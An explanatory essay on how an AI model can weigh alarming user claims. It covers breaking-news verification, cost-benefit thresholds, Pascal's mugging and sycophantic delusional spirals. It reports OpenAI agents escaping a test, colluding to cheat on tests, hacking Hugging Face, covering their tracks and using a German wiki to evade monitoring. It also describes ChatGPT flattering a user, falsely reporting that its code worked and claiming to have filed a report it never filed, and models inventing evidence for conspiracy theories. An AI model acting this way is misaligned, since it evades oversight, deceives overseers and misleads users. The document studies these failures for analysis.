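Other facts took weeks to emerge. OpenAI first said that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* describes a fuller account that OpenAI staff gave at a security conference in August. The models had been colluding to cheat on tests throughout May and June, and had escaped once before. Staff did not realise that the models had escaped again until Hugging Face announced the attack. On 26 August, Satter and Seetharaman's *OpenAI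 agents hacked Hugging Face in 700-strong swarm, tried to cover tracks* reported that about 700 agents had taken part.

An assistant with a working search tool would therefore have had to give different answers on different days.

| Date of the question | What a search could confirm | What the public did not yet know |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July | Nothing | That there had been an attack |
| 17 July | An AI agent system broke into Hugging Face | Whose model it was |
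| 22 July | OpenAI's models did it during a test | How many agents took part, and that the misbehaviour began in May |
| 27 August | About 700 agents took part | That OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German website |

OpenAI brought in researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, but it set the terms of their review, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. The review covered roughly one week and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems. An assistant can say that outsiders examined the attack but should not imply that their review was complete.

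### When nobody has announced anything

The German website was DseWiki, a little-used wiki for programmers that anyone could edit. From May 2026, AI agents made more than 15,000 edits to it. They used it as a message board to share ways to cheat on tests and avoid human monitoring. Independent researchers found the edits in late August, and a Reuters report by Seetharaman and Satter, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, made them public on 4 September. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks.

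OpenAI confirmed the incident only after that report, and did not say when it had learned about the incident. It argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. According to Nolan, no US law required OpenAI to disclose this one. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. The Commission may therefore have had the report before a web search would have found any official statement.

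A user who claimed in July that OpenAI's agents were secretly exchanging messages on an obscure German wiki would have been right, though the claim would have sounded delusional. The lack of an official statement was weak evidence against it, because companies do not always know about such things or announce them.

How weak the evidence from a lack of news reports is depends on how visible the event would be. The earlier calculation assumed that 80% of escapes would lead to a credible news report within a week, so a week without one cut the odds to about a fifth of what they were. The Hugging Face attack became public after five days, but the activity on the wiki took more than three months. If only 30% of such incidents came out within a week, a week without a report would leave the odds at about 70% of what they were. But if a user says that every bank in the country has stopped working,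 a few hours without a news report is strong evidence against it, because millions of people would have noticed.

### A procedure for checking

The assistant should first compare the date of the claimed event with its training cutoff. Anything a user describes as happening today or this week is almost certainly after that cutoff, so the assistant should search before judging it, however absurd it sounds. If it has no search tool, it should say that the event may have happened after its training ended and tell the user where to look.

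The assistant should search for the event and leave out the user's conclusion. "Hugging Face security breach" is a better query than "proof AI has escaped", which will mostly find pages by people who already believe it has. If the user has also mentioned a bank outage, the assistant should search for that separately.

First-hand sources come next, for the facts they can know directly. Hugging Face could say what had happened to its servers, and only OpenAI could easily say which of its models were running. Neither company is the best judge of whether it was negligent, so the assistant should look to outside reporting for that.

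Second-hand summaries can reverse the facts. The AI Report's *AI Chatbots Show Mixed Accuracy on Breaking News Events* described WIRED's article about Maduro as a test that used "a fabricated scenario". An assistant that found only that page would have concluded that Maduro was never captured.

Established news outlets are usually more reliable, but they can be wrong too. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, describes how *The Telegraph* and an Australian news site spread a false claim in 2025 that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. Chatbots then repeated it as fact. Some outlets mislead on purpose. *Anthropic's AI Chatbot Is Leaning More on Russian and Iranian Propaganda Sources* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) reports that, in an audit, Claude repeated 15% of the pro-Kremlin falsehoods it was asked about, citing Russian state-affiliated media each time. A bad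 search result can mislead a model more than a mistaken user can. Shapira and colleagues found that models were especially likely to adopt a wrong answer when it appeared to come from a lookup tool.

The assistant also needs to state the date of what it finds. When Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) appeared on 20 July, nobody had publicly identified the model, but that changed the next day. OpenAI updated its statement twice in the following week. Perplexity's denial in January described Maduro as president "as of late 2025", which was accurate but irrelevant to a raid in 2026.

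Finally, the assistant should say what it could not check. On 17 July, a good answer to the user with the router logs might have been, "Hugging Face says an AI agent broke into its systems last weekend. The company doesn't know yet which model was used. I found nothing connecting this to home networks, and I can't inspect your router."

### Rumour in the first hours

A search made too soon after an event may find little except rumour. After a gunman killed the American activist Charlie Kirk on 10 September 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into X, told users that the video was a joke. "Charlie Kirk is fine," it wrote, according to Futurism. It later said that Kirk was dead, then reversed itself again. Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'* adds that Grok repeated the name of a Canadian man whom X users had wrongly identified as the killer. Perplexity's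 account on X also wrongly said, a day after the shooting, that Kirk was "still alive", as NDTV's *From 'Still Alive' To 'Satirical'* (2025) reports.

People also fake evidence of real events. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* (2026) examined pictures that spread within hours of the raid. The fact-checking site PolitiFact found an invisible watermark in one of them, showing that someone had made it with Google's AI tools. An assistant that detected the watermark would have been right to call the picture fake but wrong to conclude that US forces had not captured Maduro.

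In the first hours after an event, the assistant should treat the event and its details as separate claims. It may be able to confirm that a shooting or a break-in happened well before anyone can reliably say who was responsible. Its answer may be wrong by the evening, so it should say when it searched and suggest checking again. Researchers have held debunking dialogues about an event within days of it, but there may be too few established facts for such a dialogue in the first hours.

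### What a confirmed incident changes

If the user with the strange router logs writes again on 22 July and points to OpenAI's announcement, the assistant should now agree that AI models escaped from a test and attacked a company. It should also consider similar events more likely than it did before. But the user claims that such an AI is in their home network, and the announcement is very little evidence for that.

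Even if the assistant made its prior ten times higher, at 1 in 10,000, the logs would not make the claim likely. The logs are 18 times more probable if the AI is there than if it isn't, so Bayes' rule raises the odds from 1 to 9,999 to 18 to 9,999, a probability of about 1 in 560. Ordinary malware is still a far more likely explanation.

A tenfold increase is probably too large. If an escape like July's happened every week, each one reached 1,000 home networks, and the world had a billion home networks, the chance that a particular home was affected in a given week would be 1 in a million. That is lower than the assistant's prior.

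Nobody has reported that the July attack reached anywhere near 1,000 homes. OpenAI found that the models had also used four accounts on four other online services, but it saw no evidence of wider harm to those services. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. News of the attack may make strange logs slightly weaker evidence of an attack, because many people will check their routers for the first time and find traffic that was always there.

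The estimate would be very different for a user who worked at Hugging Face or ran one of the four services. An assistant that has confirmed an incident should therefore ask whether the user is connected to any of the organisations involved.

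## Choosing what to recommend when the probability is low and the stakes are high

A homeowner can be almost certain that the house won't burn down this year and still buy insurance. Deciding what to do requires weighing how bad each outcome would be as well as how likely the evidence makes it. An assistant can therefore tell the user with the router logs that an uncontrolled AI is very unlikely and recommend a precaution in the same reply. The severity of a disaster can justify a precaution that takes little time or money, without making the disaster any more likely.

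### When a precaution is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the threat is real, C the cost of an action, and L the loss that the action would avert if the threat is real. Someone who acts pays C whatever happens. Someone who does nothing has a probability p of losing L, which is an expected loss of p × L. On average, acting is better when p × L is greater than C, or in other words when

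p > C / L

The loss from acting and the loss it would avert can be measured in dollars, hours or anything else, as long as both use the same unit. Suppose filing a report costs $10 and would avert a loss of $100,000. Reporting is then worthwhile if the probability of the threat is above 0.01%. Leaving one's job and home to avert the same loss might cost $50,000, so the probability would have to be above 50%. Based on the router logs, the probability of an uncontrolled AI was about 0.02%. At that probability, a $10 report averts an expected loss of $20, but leaving home would be justified only if the probability were more than 2,500 times higher.

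The 0.02% estimate came from one choice of prior, and other reasonable priors gave 0.002% to 0.2%. The lowest estimate would not justify a report, and none comes close to justifying leaving home. The assistant can therefore advise firmly against leaving, but should be more tentative about the report.

People who argue from high stakes often set L too high by counting all the harm the threat could do instead of only the part the action would prevent. If a report has only a one in ten chance of getting anyone to stop the AI in time, L falls to 10,000 and the threshold rises to 0.1%, so a probability of 0.02% no longer justifies the report. Likewise, moving house would not stop an AI from attacking banks, so a user who moves can count only what the move saves their own household.

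The formula also leaves out the value of waiting. A user who waits a week can still resign, but may not be able to get the job back after resigning. If better evidence is likely to arrive before the threat could cause harm, the probability needed to justify an irreversible step should be higher than C/L.

The most useful precaution may have little to do with the threat theory. Based on the same logs, the probability of ordinary malware is about 80%. If malware would cost the user 500 and a scan costs 10, the scan is worthwhile whenever that probability is above 2%, so the assistant can recommend it without giving the AI theory any credence.

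### A ladder of actions

An assistant can first recommend steps that take little time or money and are easy to undo. These steps also give the user information that helps them decide whether to go further.

1. Preserve the evidence. The user saves the logs and notes the date and time before restarting the router, which may erase them.
2. Run a test that could prove the theory wrong.
3. Ask someone competent, such as the internet provider or a technician, and show them the logs before mentioning the theory.
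4. Report to the body that handles this kind of incident.
5. Take costly or irreversible steps, such as withdrawing savings or leaving home.

If someone is in immediate danger, the user should call the emergency services without working through the list.

People often skip the test, or choose one that can only confirm what they believe. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) criticises experiments on AI scheming by comparing them with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The trainers wrote down the most impressive signs, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan, without asking how often such combinations would come up by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then documented every interaction with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

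The user with the router logs has also written down the most striking observations. The equivalent of Terrace's full record is last month's log, if the router still has it. If the same bursts of traffic appear there, an AI that escaped this week did not cause them. The user should agree beforehand that this result would count against the theory. Otherwise the user could too easily decide afterwards that the AI arrived earlier. Asking the phone whether an AI controls it is a poor test, because the user could take either answer as confirmation.

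### Where to report

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) takes reports of cyber incidents. Its *Sharing Cyber Event Information* (2022) lists what to report: unauthorised access, malicious code, phishing messages, repeated scans or attempts to break in, ransomware against critical infrastructure, and denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system with traffic) lasting more than 12 hours. A report should give the date, time and place, the type of activity, a detailed account, the number of people or systems affected, the severity, and the organisation's name and contact details. CISA warns that it may be unable to act without full contact details.

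The document is for governments and companies that run critical infrastructure. It would suit an employee of a power company who had found malicious code on a control system. Someone whose home router is behaving strangely should start with their internet provider.

A 2025 California law, *CA SB53*, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to provide a way for developers and members of the public to report a "critical safety incident" involving AI. The office's web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a confidential portal. A report must give the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved a company's internal use of a model.

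Most threat theories would not qualify. The law covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also covers loss of control of a model, and theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), if death or injury results. An incident that harmed nobody could still qualify if a model deceived its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

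The law requires the office to review reports from developers but only permits it to review reports from the public. An assistant that suggests the portal should therefore not promise that anyone will investigate.

If the user's evidence is a strange conversation with a chatbot, it is better to suggest contacting the company that made the chatbot first. The California law requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a way for people to contact them whenever they release a new model. Users in other countries need other channels, so the assistant should find out where the user is before naming an agency.

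### What reports cost the people who receive them

If ChatGPT urged one in 100,000 of its 1.2 billion weekly users to file a report, and they all did, recipients would get 12,000 reports a week. Reading them at fifteen minutes each would take 3,000 hours, or the full working week of 75 people. The burden of reporting has to include this time. If each report imposes a burden of 15 units on the recipient as well as 10 on the user, the probability threshold rises from 0.01% to 0.025%, and a report at 0.02% is no longer worth making.

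Those 12,000 reports would also test the assistant's estimate. If every user had evidence as good as the router logs, and 0.02% were the right probability for each report, two or three reports a week, or about 125 a year, would describe a real uncontrolled AI. If competent investigators looked into a year's reports and found none, the assistant's prior was too high.

There is some evidence that large numbers of poor reports can take resources away from genuine cases, though it comes from other kinds of report. Investigators of online crimes against children told a New Mexico court that most of the alerts from Meta's platforms lacked essential evidence and that the volume was diverting resources from genuine cases, according to Digital Watch's *Meta AI flood of unusable abuse tips overwhelms US investigators*. This was testimony in a lawsuit against Meta rather than a measurement, but the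 problem is plausible because someone has to read each report to tell whether it is useful.

Even good reports can overload the people who receive them. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free data-transfer program with perhaps thirty billion installations. The project used to receive many worthless security reports written with AI, and closed the scheme that paid people for finding flaws. Stenberg says in Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* that by spring 2026 a growing number of good reports had replaced the worthless ones. In *The pressure* (2026), he describes getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and spending almost every day checking them. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026* mentions 18 arriving within 24 hours, as many as used to arrive in two months. These reports at least lead to repairs, whereas a false report of an escaped AI would take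 similar attention without fixing anything.

An assistant should therefore recommend reporting when the user has evidence the recipient could use and probably lacks, such as a malicious file or a first-hand observation from inside an affected company. When a large outage is already in the news, another report that an app has stopped working adds almost nothing. But the assistant should not discourage the power company employee with the malicious code, because the probability of a real attack in that case may be several per cent, far above the threshold even after counting the recipient's time.

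### Whether high stakes justify weaker evidence

Some people think a grave enough danger calls for a looser standard of evidence. Summerfield and colleagues raise this as an objection to their own paper. On this view, AI scheming could be catastrophic, so researchers should accept any kind of data as evidence of it, which might let people take control measures before it is too late. The argument has some force, since there might be no proof until the catastrophe happens.

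Summerfield and colleagues reply that adjusting an assessment of the evidence to suit the importance of the outcome can lead to groupthink and confirmation bias, and that work which isn't credible damages the whole field. One of their examples is the well-known story that OpenAI's GPT-4 pretended to be blind when it tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that keeps bots out of websites. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and was operating the browser, because the model could not use the web. Another study counted an AI's unexpected chess moves as hacking because the AI might have been trying to confuse its opponent, but they could also have been bad moves.

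The reply is right about belief, and the action threshold addresses most of the concern behind the objection. The stakes are already in the formula as L, which is why a probability of 0.02% can justify acting. Raising p because the danger is grave counts the stakes twice. Suppose an assistant raised its estimate from 0.02% to 1% for this reason. The expected loss would go from 20 to 1,000, and a precaution costing 900 would look worthwhile even though it cost 45 times the correct expected loss. The user would also overestimate the danger they were in.

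The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is much stronger evidence of AI misbehaviour than the laboratory anecdotes that Summerfield and colleagues criticised in 2025. Hugging Face had thousands of recorded events from which to establish what had happened, so it did not need a looser standard of evidence. Summerfield and colleagues also accept that fast progress sometimes justifies publishing early, rougher findings, which is compatible with their position as long as the findings are labelled preliminary. An assistant can likewise pass on a weak warning if it says that the warning is weak.

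Imagining a disaster in detail helps with estimating L, but it can distort estimates of p, because a vivid story feels more probable. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters then estimate how likely and how costly each one is. The idea comes from a US terrorism insurance programme, which asked insurers to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. An insurer can estimate those losses without believing that the attack will happen.

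Carpenter and colleagues support the separation with a mathematical model rather than a trial, but it is easy for an assistant to apply. The assistant can estimate the probability before it describes what an escaped AI might do, or it can give a second copy of itself the evidence without the story and compare the two estimates.

### Pascal's mugging

The threshold C/L gets smaller as L grows, so someone who can make L as large as they like can seem to justify any action. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people if the victim refuses. One standard way of setting priors does not make this absurd threat improbable enough to ignore. It halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of information needed to describe it, but a very short description can specify an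 enormous number. In Yudkowsky's notation, "3^^3" is about 7.6 trillion, and adding two more arrows gives a number too large to write out. The number of lives at stake grows much faster than the probability shrinks, so by this calculation the victim should pay.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers the philosopher Blaise Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in exchange for his wallet, which is worth one happy day. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will deliver. His expected gain is 100 days and he would lose only one, so he hands over the wallet.

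Almost everyone agrees that Pascal should have kept his money, but they disagree about why. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that the probability that someone can decide the fate of a given number of people should fall in proportion to that number, since very few people can be in that position. Under that rule, threatening more people does not increase the expected loss. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, objects that a prior this low could be impossible to overcome. Someone who held it would keep refusing even after the mugger had torn open the sky to prove the magic was real. Yudkowsky still finds no better candidate than Hanson's penalty combined with the complexity penalty.

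Other proposals are to ignore probabilities below some cutoff, or to limit how much any outcome can count. Both would stop the mugger. But any cutoff is arbitrary, and with a limit, further deaths eventually make almost no difference to the decision.

An assistant can give good advice about threat theories without settling this, because their probabilities are rarely so small. A chance of 0.02% is 1 in 5,000, and people sensibly take precautions against risks of that size. The EA Forum entry *Pascal's mugging* notes that the term requires both a very small probability and very high stakes, but that people sometimes apply it to any high-stakes case. An assistant that did so could dismiss a real warning just because the danger was large.

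The puzzle matters more when a user raises the stakes during a conversation. Early in Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal allows a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would repay 100 livres, but finds a promise of 20,000 livres much less credible, partly because the mugger probably doesn't have that much money. The assistant can respond in the same way. If a user fails to persuade it and then adds that billions of people will die, the number is not new evidence that the AI exists. The assistant should also ask how the user's proposed action would save any of them. If the user is thinking of leaving their job and home, for example, doing so would save no one.

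## How agreement strengthens a false belief

An assistant can raise the stakes of a conversation as easily as a user can. In May 2025 ChatGPT told Allan Brooks, the recruiter who reported non-existent security threats to authorities in two countries, that he had broken the encryption on which banks and governments rely. He started warning people nine days after asking it about the number pi. Their conversation had become a *delusional spiral*, a long exchange in which user and chatbot strengthen each other's commitment to a false belief. Brooks shared the whole transcript, so outsiders could trace how this happened.

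### From pi to a security emergency

DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, draws on more than 3,000 pages of that transcript. Brooks was 47, a divorced father of three with no history of mental illness, and had used ChatGPT for years for recipes and advice. On 6 May he watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son and asked ChatGPT to explain the number. The discussion moved to physics, and Brooks said that current methods seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, thought ChatGPT shifted at that point from fairly accurate answers to flattery.

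Brooks had doubts from the start. Around midnight he asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy". When he pointed out that he had not finished high school, it listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, such as Leonardo da Vinci. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times in three weeks, and ChatGPT reassured him every time. Together these reassurances were little better evidence than a single one, because they all came from the same chatbot.

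ChatGPT named the new theory "chronoarithmics". According to the theory, numbers change over time, an idea vague enough to apply to almost anything, and ChatGPT suggested uses in logistics, astronomy and cryptography. When Brooks wanted proof, ChatGPT wrote real programs to attack standard encryption. The programs made little progress, but ChatGPT falsely reported that they had worked, and Brooks could not program, so he had no way to tell. The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at the formulas and programs for the Times, said that a language model asked for code to verify something will often "just cheat".

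The supposed success turned a theory about numbers into a threat theory, because anyone who could break standard encryption could attack banks and governments. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) dates the first warnings to 15 May. ChatGPT urged Brooks to write to officials at the US National Security Agency and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, and he did, attaching documents it had prepared. He messaged cryptography experts on LinkedIn, and called himself an independent researcher in his profile after ChatGPT told him people would then take him seriously. He also phoned the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and insisted that the person who answered write down his message.

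None of the recipients could use the emails, because there was no working attack to examine. A mathematician at a US federal agency replied and asked for proof. A careful assistant would have asked for it before drafting any emails.

### How ChatGPT explained the silence

Almost nobody else answered. ChatGPT told Brooks that people were staying quiet because his findings were so serious. On 17 May it added that "real-time passive surveillance by at least one national security agency is now probable". Brooks started looking through the curtains before he went out and checked for unfamiliar faces when he took his son to school.

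Government agencies ignore many unsolicited messages, so their silence was no evidence of surveillance. But ChatGPT's explanation gave Brooks a second threat to fear, and further silence would then seem to confirm both.

ChatGPT dealt with doubters in a similar way. When Brooks's brother told him he seemed manic, ChatGPT replied that "not everyone is ready to glimpse what's under the veil" and offered to help write a simpler version of the story for his brother. By then Brooks trusted the chatbot more than he trusted his brother. Some of his friends had seen the screenshots and become excited too, so they were not a useful check on his belief.

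Brooks stopped believing in the theory on 24 May. By then ChatGPT was claiming that it had decoded a message from aliens, and Brooks had written to a famous astronomer and dozens of junior researchers. He could understand why the astronomer ignored him, but not why all the junior researchers did. He described the discovery to Gemini as a hypothetical and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". For half an hour he copied each chatbot's arguments to the other, until ChatGPT admitted that the discoveries were false.

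The Times reporters thought Gemini succeeded because it received the whole story in one message instead of helping to build it. They tested this by giving Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from the middle of the conversation. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, confirming the supposed breakthroughs.

However, starting a new conversation was not enough on its own. Milton reports that Brooks had already consulted Gemini about a week earlier, using questions he later realised were leading. Gemini replied that if the theory were viable, he would have a mind "almost unprecedented in human history". The reply was conditional and arguably true, but it encouraged him. The question on 24 May was more neutral. This is only one case, but it suggests that a second opinion works better when the user starts a new conversation and doesn't signal the answer they hope for.

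ChatGPT kept misleading Brooks even after it gave up the theory. When he demanded that it report itself to OpenAI, it claimed to have marked the conversation for human review as a "high-severity incident". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the full transcript and found this so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained the ability to file reports. OpenAI confirmed that it had not, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025). ChatGPT had adjusted its answers to what Brooks wanted, which was no longer to be a genius but to have someone take his complaint seriously.

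Adler also ran OpenAI's automated classifiers on one of the conversations, of more than 200 messages. They labelled 86% of ChatGPT's messages as unwavering agreement and 91% as flattering Brooks for being unique. OpenAI therefore had tools that could have detected the pattern, although the labels do not identify which agreement was mistaken. When Brooks wrote to customer support about what had happened, most of the replies were generic, and some offered advice about personalisation settings. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress. Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025.

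It is hard to say how much of this ChatGPT caused. Brooks was sleeping and eating badly and used cannabis. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the transcript, saw signs of "a manic episode with psychotic features", while Brooks's therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional.

### A spiral without any irrationality

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations between a chatbot and a user who always applies Bayes' rule correctly. This user lacks the credulity that could be blamed for the whole Brooks episode.

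The simulated user wants to know which of two claims is true, for example that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous, and starts by giving each a 50% chance. In the simulation, the true answer is "safe". Each round of conversation has four steps.

1. The user voices a view, choosing it at random in proportion to their belief. A user who is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 60% of the time.
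2. The bot privately looks up two facts. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the true answer and a 2/5 chance of pointing towards the false one.
3. The bot picks a fact to report. In a sycophantic reply, it makes whichever claim will most increase the user's confidence in the view they just voiced, even if it has to invent the claim. In an impartial reply, it reports one of the two facts at random.
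4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the bot is impartial.

Chandra and colleagues varied the sycophancy rate, the share of replies that are sycophantic, from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. At each rate, they simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic" spiral if the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim.

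A fact that points towards "dangerous" is 1.5 times as probable if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe (3/5 divided by 2/5). One such fact raises the user's odds that vaccines are dangerous from 1 to 1.5, which is a rise in probability from 50% to 60%. A fact that points towards "safe" cancels it out, so the user's belief depends only on how many more facts they have heard on one side than on the other. Six more facts for "dangerous" than for "safe" raise the probability to 92%. Twelve more raise the odds to 1.5^12, or about 130 to 1, which is just over 99%.

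With an impartial bot, the false claim has less than a 1% chance of ever gaining a lead of twelve, because most of the facts point the other way. With a bot that always flatters, the reported facts follow the user's stated views, so whichever claim gets ahead early tends to stay ahead. Half of these users become certain of the truth and half become certain of the falsehood. Even a sycophancy rate of 10% produced significantly more catastrophic spirals than an impartial bot did. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimated sycophancy rate of 50% to 70% for a range of leading models.

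The bot in this model only agrees with the user's latest message, without trying to promote any particular belief, and the user's false certainty builds up as a result. Chandra and colleagues tested whether the agreement mattered by simulating another bot that invented claims at random, regardless of the user's views. That bot also misled some users, but at every setting it misled fewer than the sycophantic bot did.

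### True facts and forewarned users

In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, preventing a sycophantic chatbot from inventing facts made spirals into false belief less common. But the bot could still choose which of two true facts to report, and spirals still became more common as the sycophancy rate rose.

Suppose the bot in the model always picks the more agreeable of two true facts. When the user voices the false view, the bot can support it unless both facts point the other way, which happens 36% of the time. So this user hears support for the false view 64% of the time, compared with 40% from an impartial bot.

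At first the effect is balanced, because an undecided user voices the true view half the time and gets extra support for that too. But once the user is more than about 71% sure of the false claim, most of what they hear supports it. Hearing three more facts for the false claim than against it, which can easily happen by chance, takes them from 50% to 77% sure. Overall, a user of this bot has roughly a 15% chance of eventually becoming 99% sure of something false, even though every fact they heard was true.

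The other remedy is to warn users. Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who knew fully how a sycophantic bot behaves but had to work out during the conversation how often this one was sycophantic. This greatly reduced the number of spirals, but they were still significantly more common than with an impartial bot when the sycophancy rate was between 10% and 50%. Above 50%, spirals became less common because constant agreement is easy to notice and discount. However, a user who discounts everything the bot says does not discover the truth, and their confidence stays close to 50%.

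Brooks had some warning. He asked ChatGPT whether it realised what a "hype man" it had become, and he continued even after it agreed.

Combining the two remedies, warning users and limiting the bot to true facts, did not eliminate spirals either. Among users who had been warned, the bot that reported only true facts did more damage than the one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selectively chosen facts are harder to detect than invented ones.

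These results show that sycophancy can mislead a rational person, but not how often it will. Chandra and colleagues chose settings they considered plausible, and say that changing them alters the exact rates but not the general patterns. They describe the ideal user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. But the simulated user has only one source of information, while a real person can ask a friend or, as Brooks did, a different chatbot. On the other hand, the simulated conversations are more informative than Brooks's were, because each impartial reply contains a new fact, while ChatGPT often just repeated its reassurance.

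The 50% starting point matters a great deal for threat theories. A user who began with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would need a lead of 40 facts, instead of twelve, to reach 99%. Such a user would also almost never voice the false view, so a sycophantic bot would usually confirm the true one. The model therefore explains how an open question can turn into a certainty, but not why someone would start taking an extreme idea seriously. In Brooks's case, that happened through a series of smaller claims, few of which sounded alarming when he first heard them.

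### Chatbots told to argue for a conspiracy

Experiments on people support part of this account. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 3,996 Americans in total. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only those who rated it between 25 and 75. These participants then discussed the theory with a chatbot, typically sending four or five messages, and rated their belief again.

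The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for or against the theory, and in three of the four studies they also allowed it to invent evidence. The results therefore measure how much a chatbot can change people's beliefs when instructed to. They do not show how often an ordinary assistant does this without being told.

Study 1 used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief rose by an average of 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. These effects did not differ significantly in size. Study 2 used the standard GPT-4o, which followed the instruction to promote the theory 97% of the time. The results were similar, with a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9.

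Individual changes could be much larger. During the conversation, one participant in Study 2 went from 49% to 99% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. In Study 1, though, arguing against the theory moved more participants by at least 40 points (16%) than arguing for it did (7%).

Participants in Study 1 preferred the chatbot that argued for the theory. They rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 out of 5, against 3.84 for the chatbot that argued against) and said it gave them more new information. They also found it more collaborative and no more biased, and their trust in AI increased more. Results were similar in Study 2, although the difference in trust was not quite significant. One likely reason for this preference is that participants had chosen theories they already found partly credible, so arguing against the theory meant challenging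 their judgment. A company choosing between the two chatbots based on these ratings would have picked the one that misled people.

### Selective truth

In Study 3 the researchers no longer allowed the standard GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. Belief rose by only 4.6 points when it argued for the theory, but still fell by 11.0 points when it argued against it. Of its arguments for the theories, 5.9% were clearly false, down from 22.8% in Study 2.

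Some of this improvement came from the model not following its instructions. In about 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote the theory, it did not try to do so, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as in Study 2.

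It did this through *selective truth* (also called paltering), which means choosing true statements to create a false impression. An assistant could do the same to the user with the flashing traffic lights. It could say that OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July 2026, that OpenAI knew about its agents' activity on a German wiki for weeks before confirming it, and that researchers think people might fail to notice the most severe losses of control. Each statement is well supported, so a line-by-line fact-check would find no errors, even though none of them is about traffic lights.

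Such a reply leaves out the evidence that would lower the estimate, like how often traffic lights fail for ordinary reasons. An instruction to be truthful needs to cover the impression the whole reply gives, as well as its individual sentences.

The size of the improvement in Study 3 is a little uncertain. Costello and colleagues recruited its participants separately from those in Study 2, who were on average about eleven years older. This makes the comparison between the two studies less reliable than the comparisons within each one.

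### Which models refused

Study 4 tested four newer models, again with permission to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told each model to argue for the theory.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | Average change in belief | Arguments that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 89% |
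| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 4% |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most of these conversations and refused outright in about one in six, so participants ended up believing the theory less. A capable model can therefore resist an instruction to mislead people, but the results for the other three models show that developers cannot assume it will. Of those three, Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest effect on belief and made the fewest false claims, which again suggests that a persuasive case does not need many lies.

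GPT-5.2 may have resisted because the theories were false, or because they were conspiracy theories. The study can't distinguish these explanations well, because an automated fact-check rated 91% of participants' theories across the studies as false and 2% as true. A model that argued against every conspiracy theory would also have done well in this study, but it could miss real threats.

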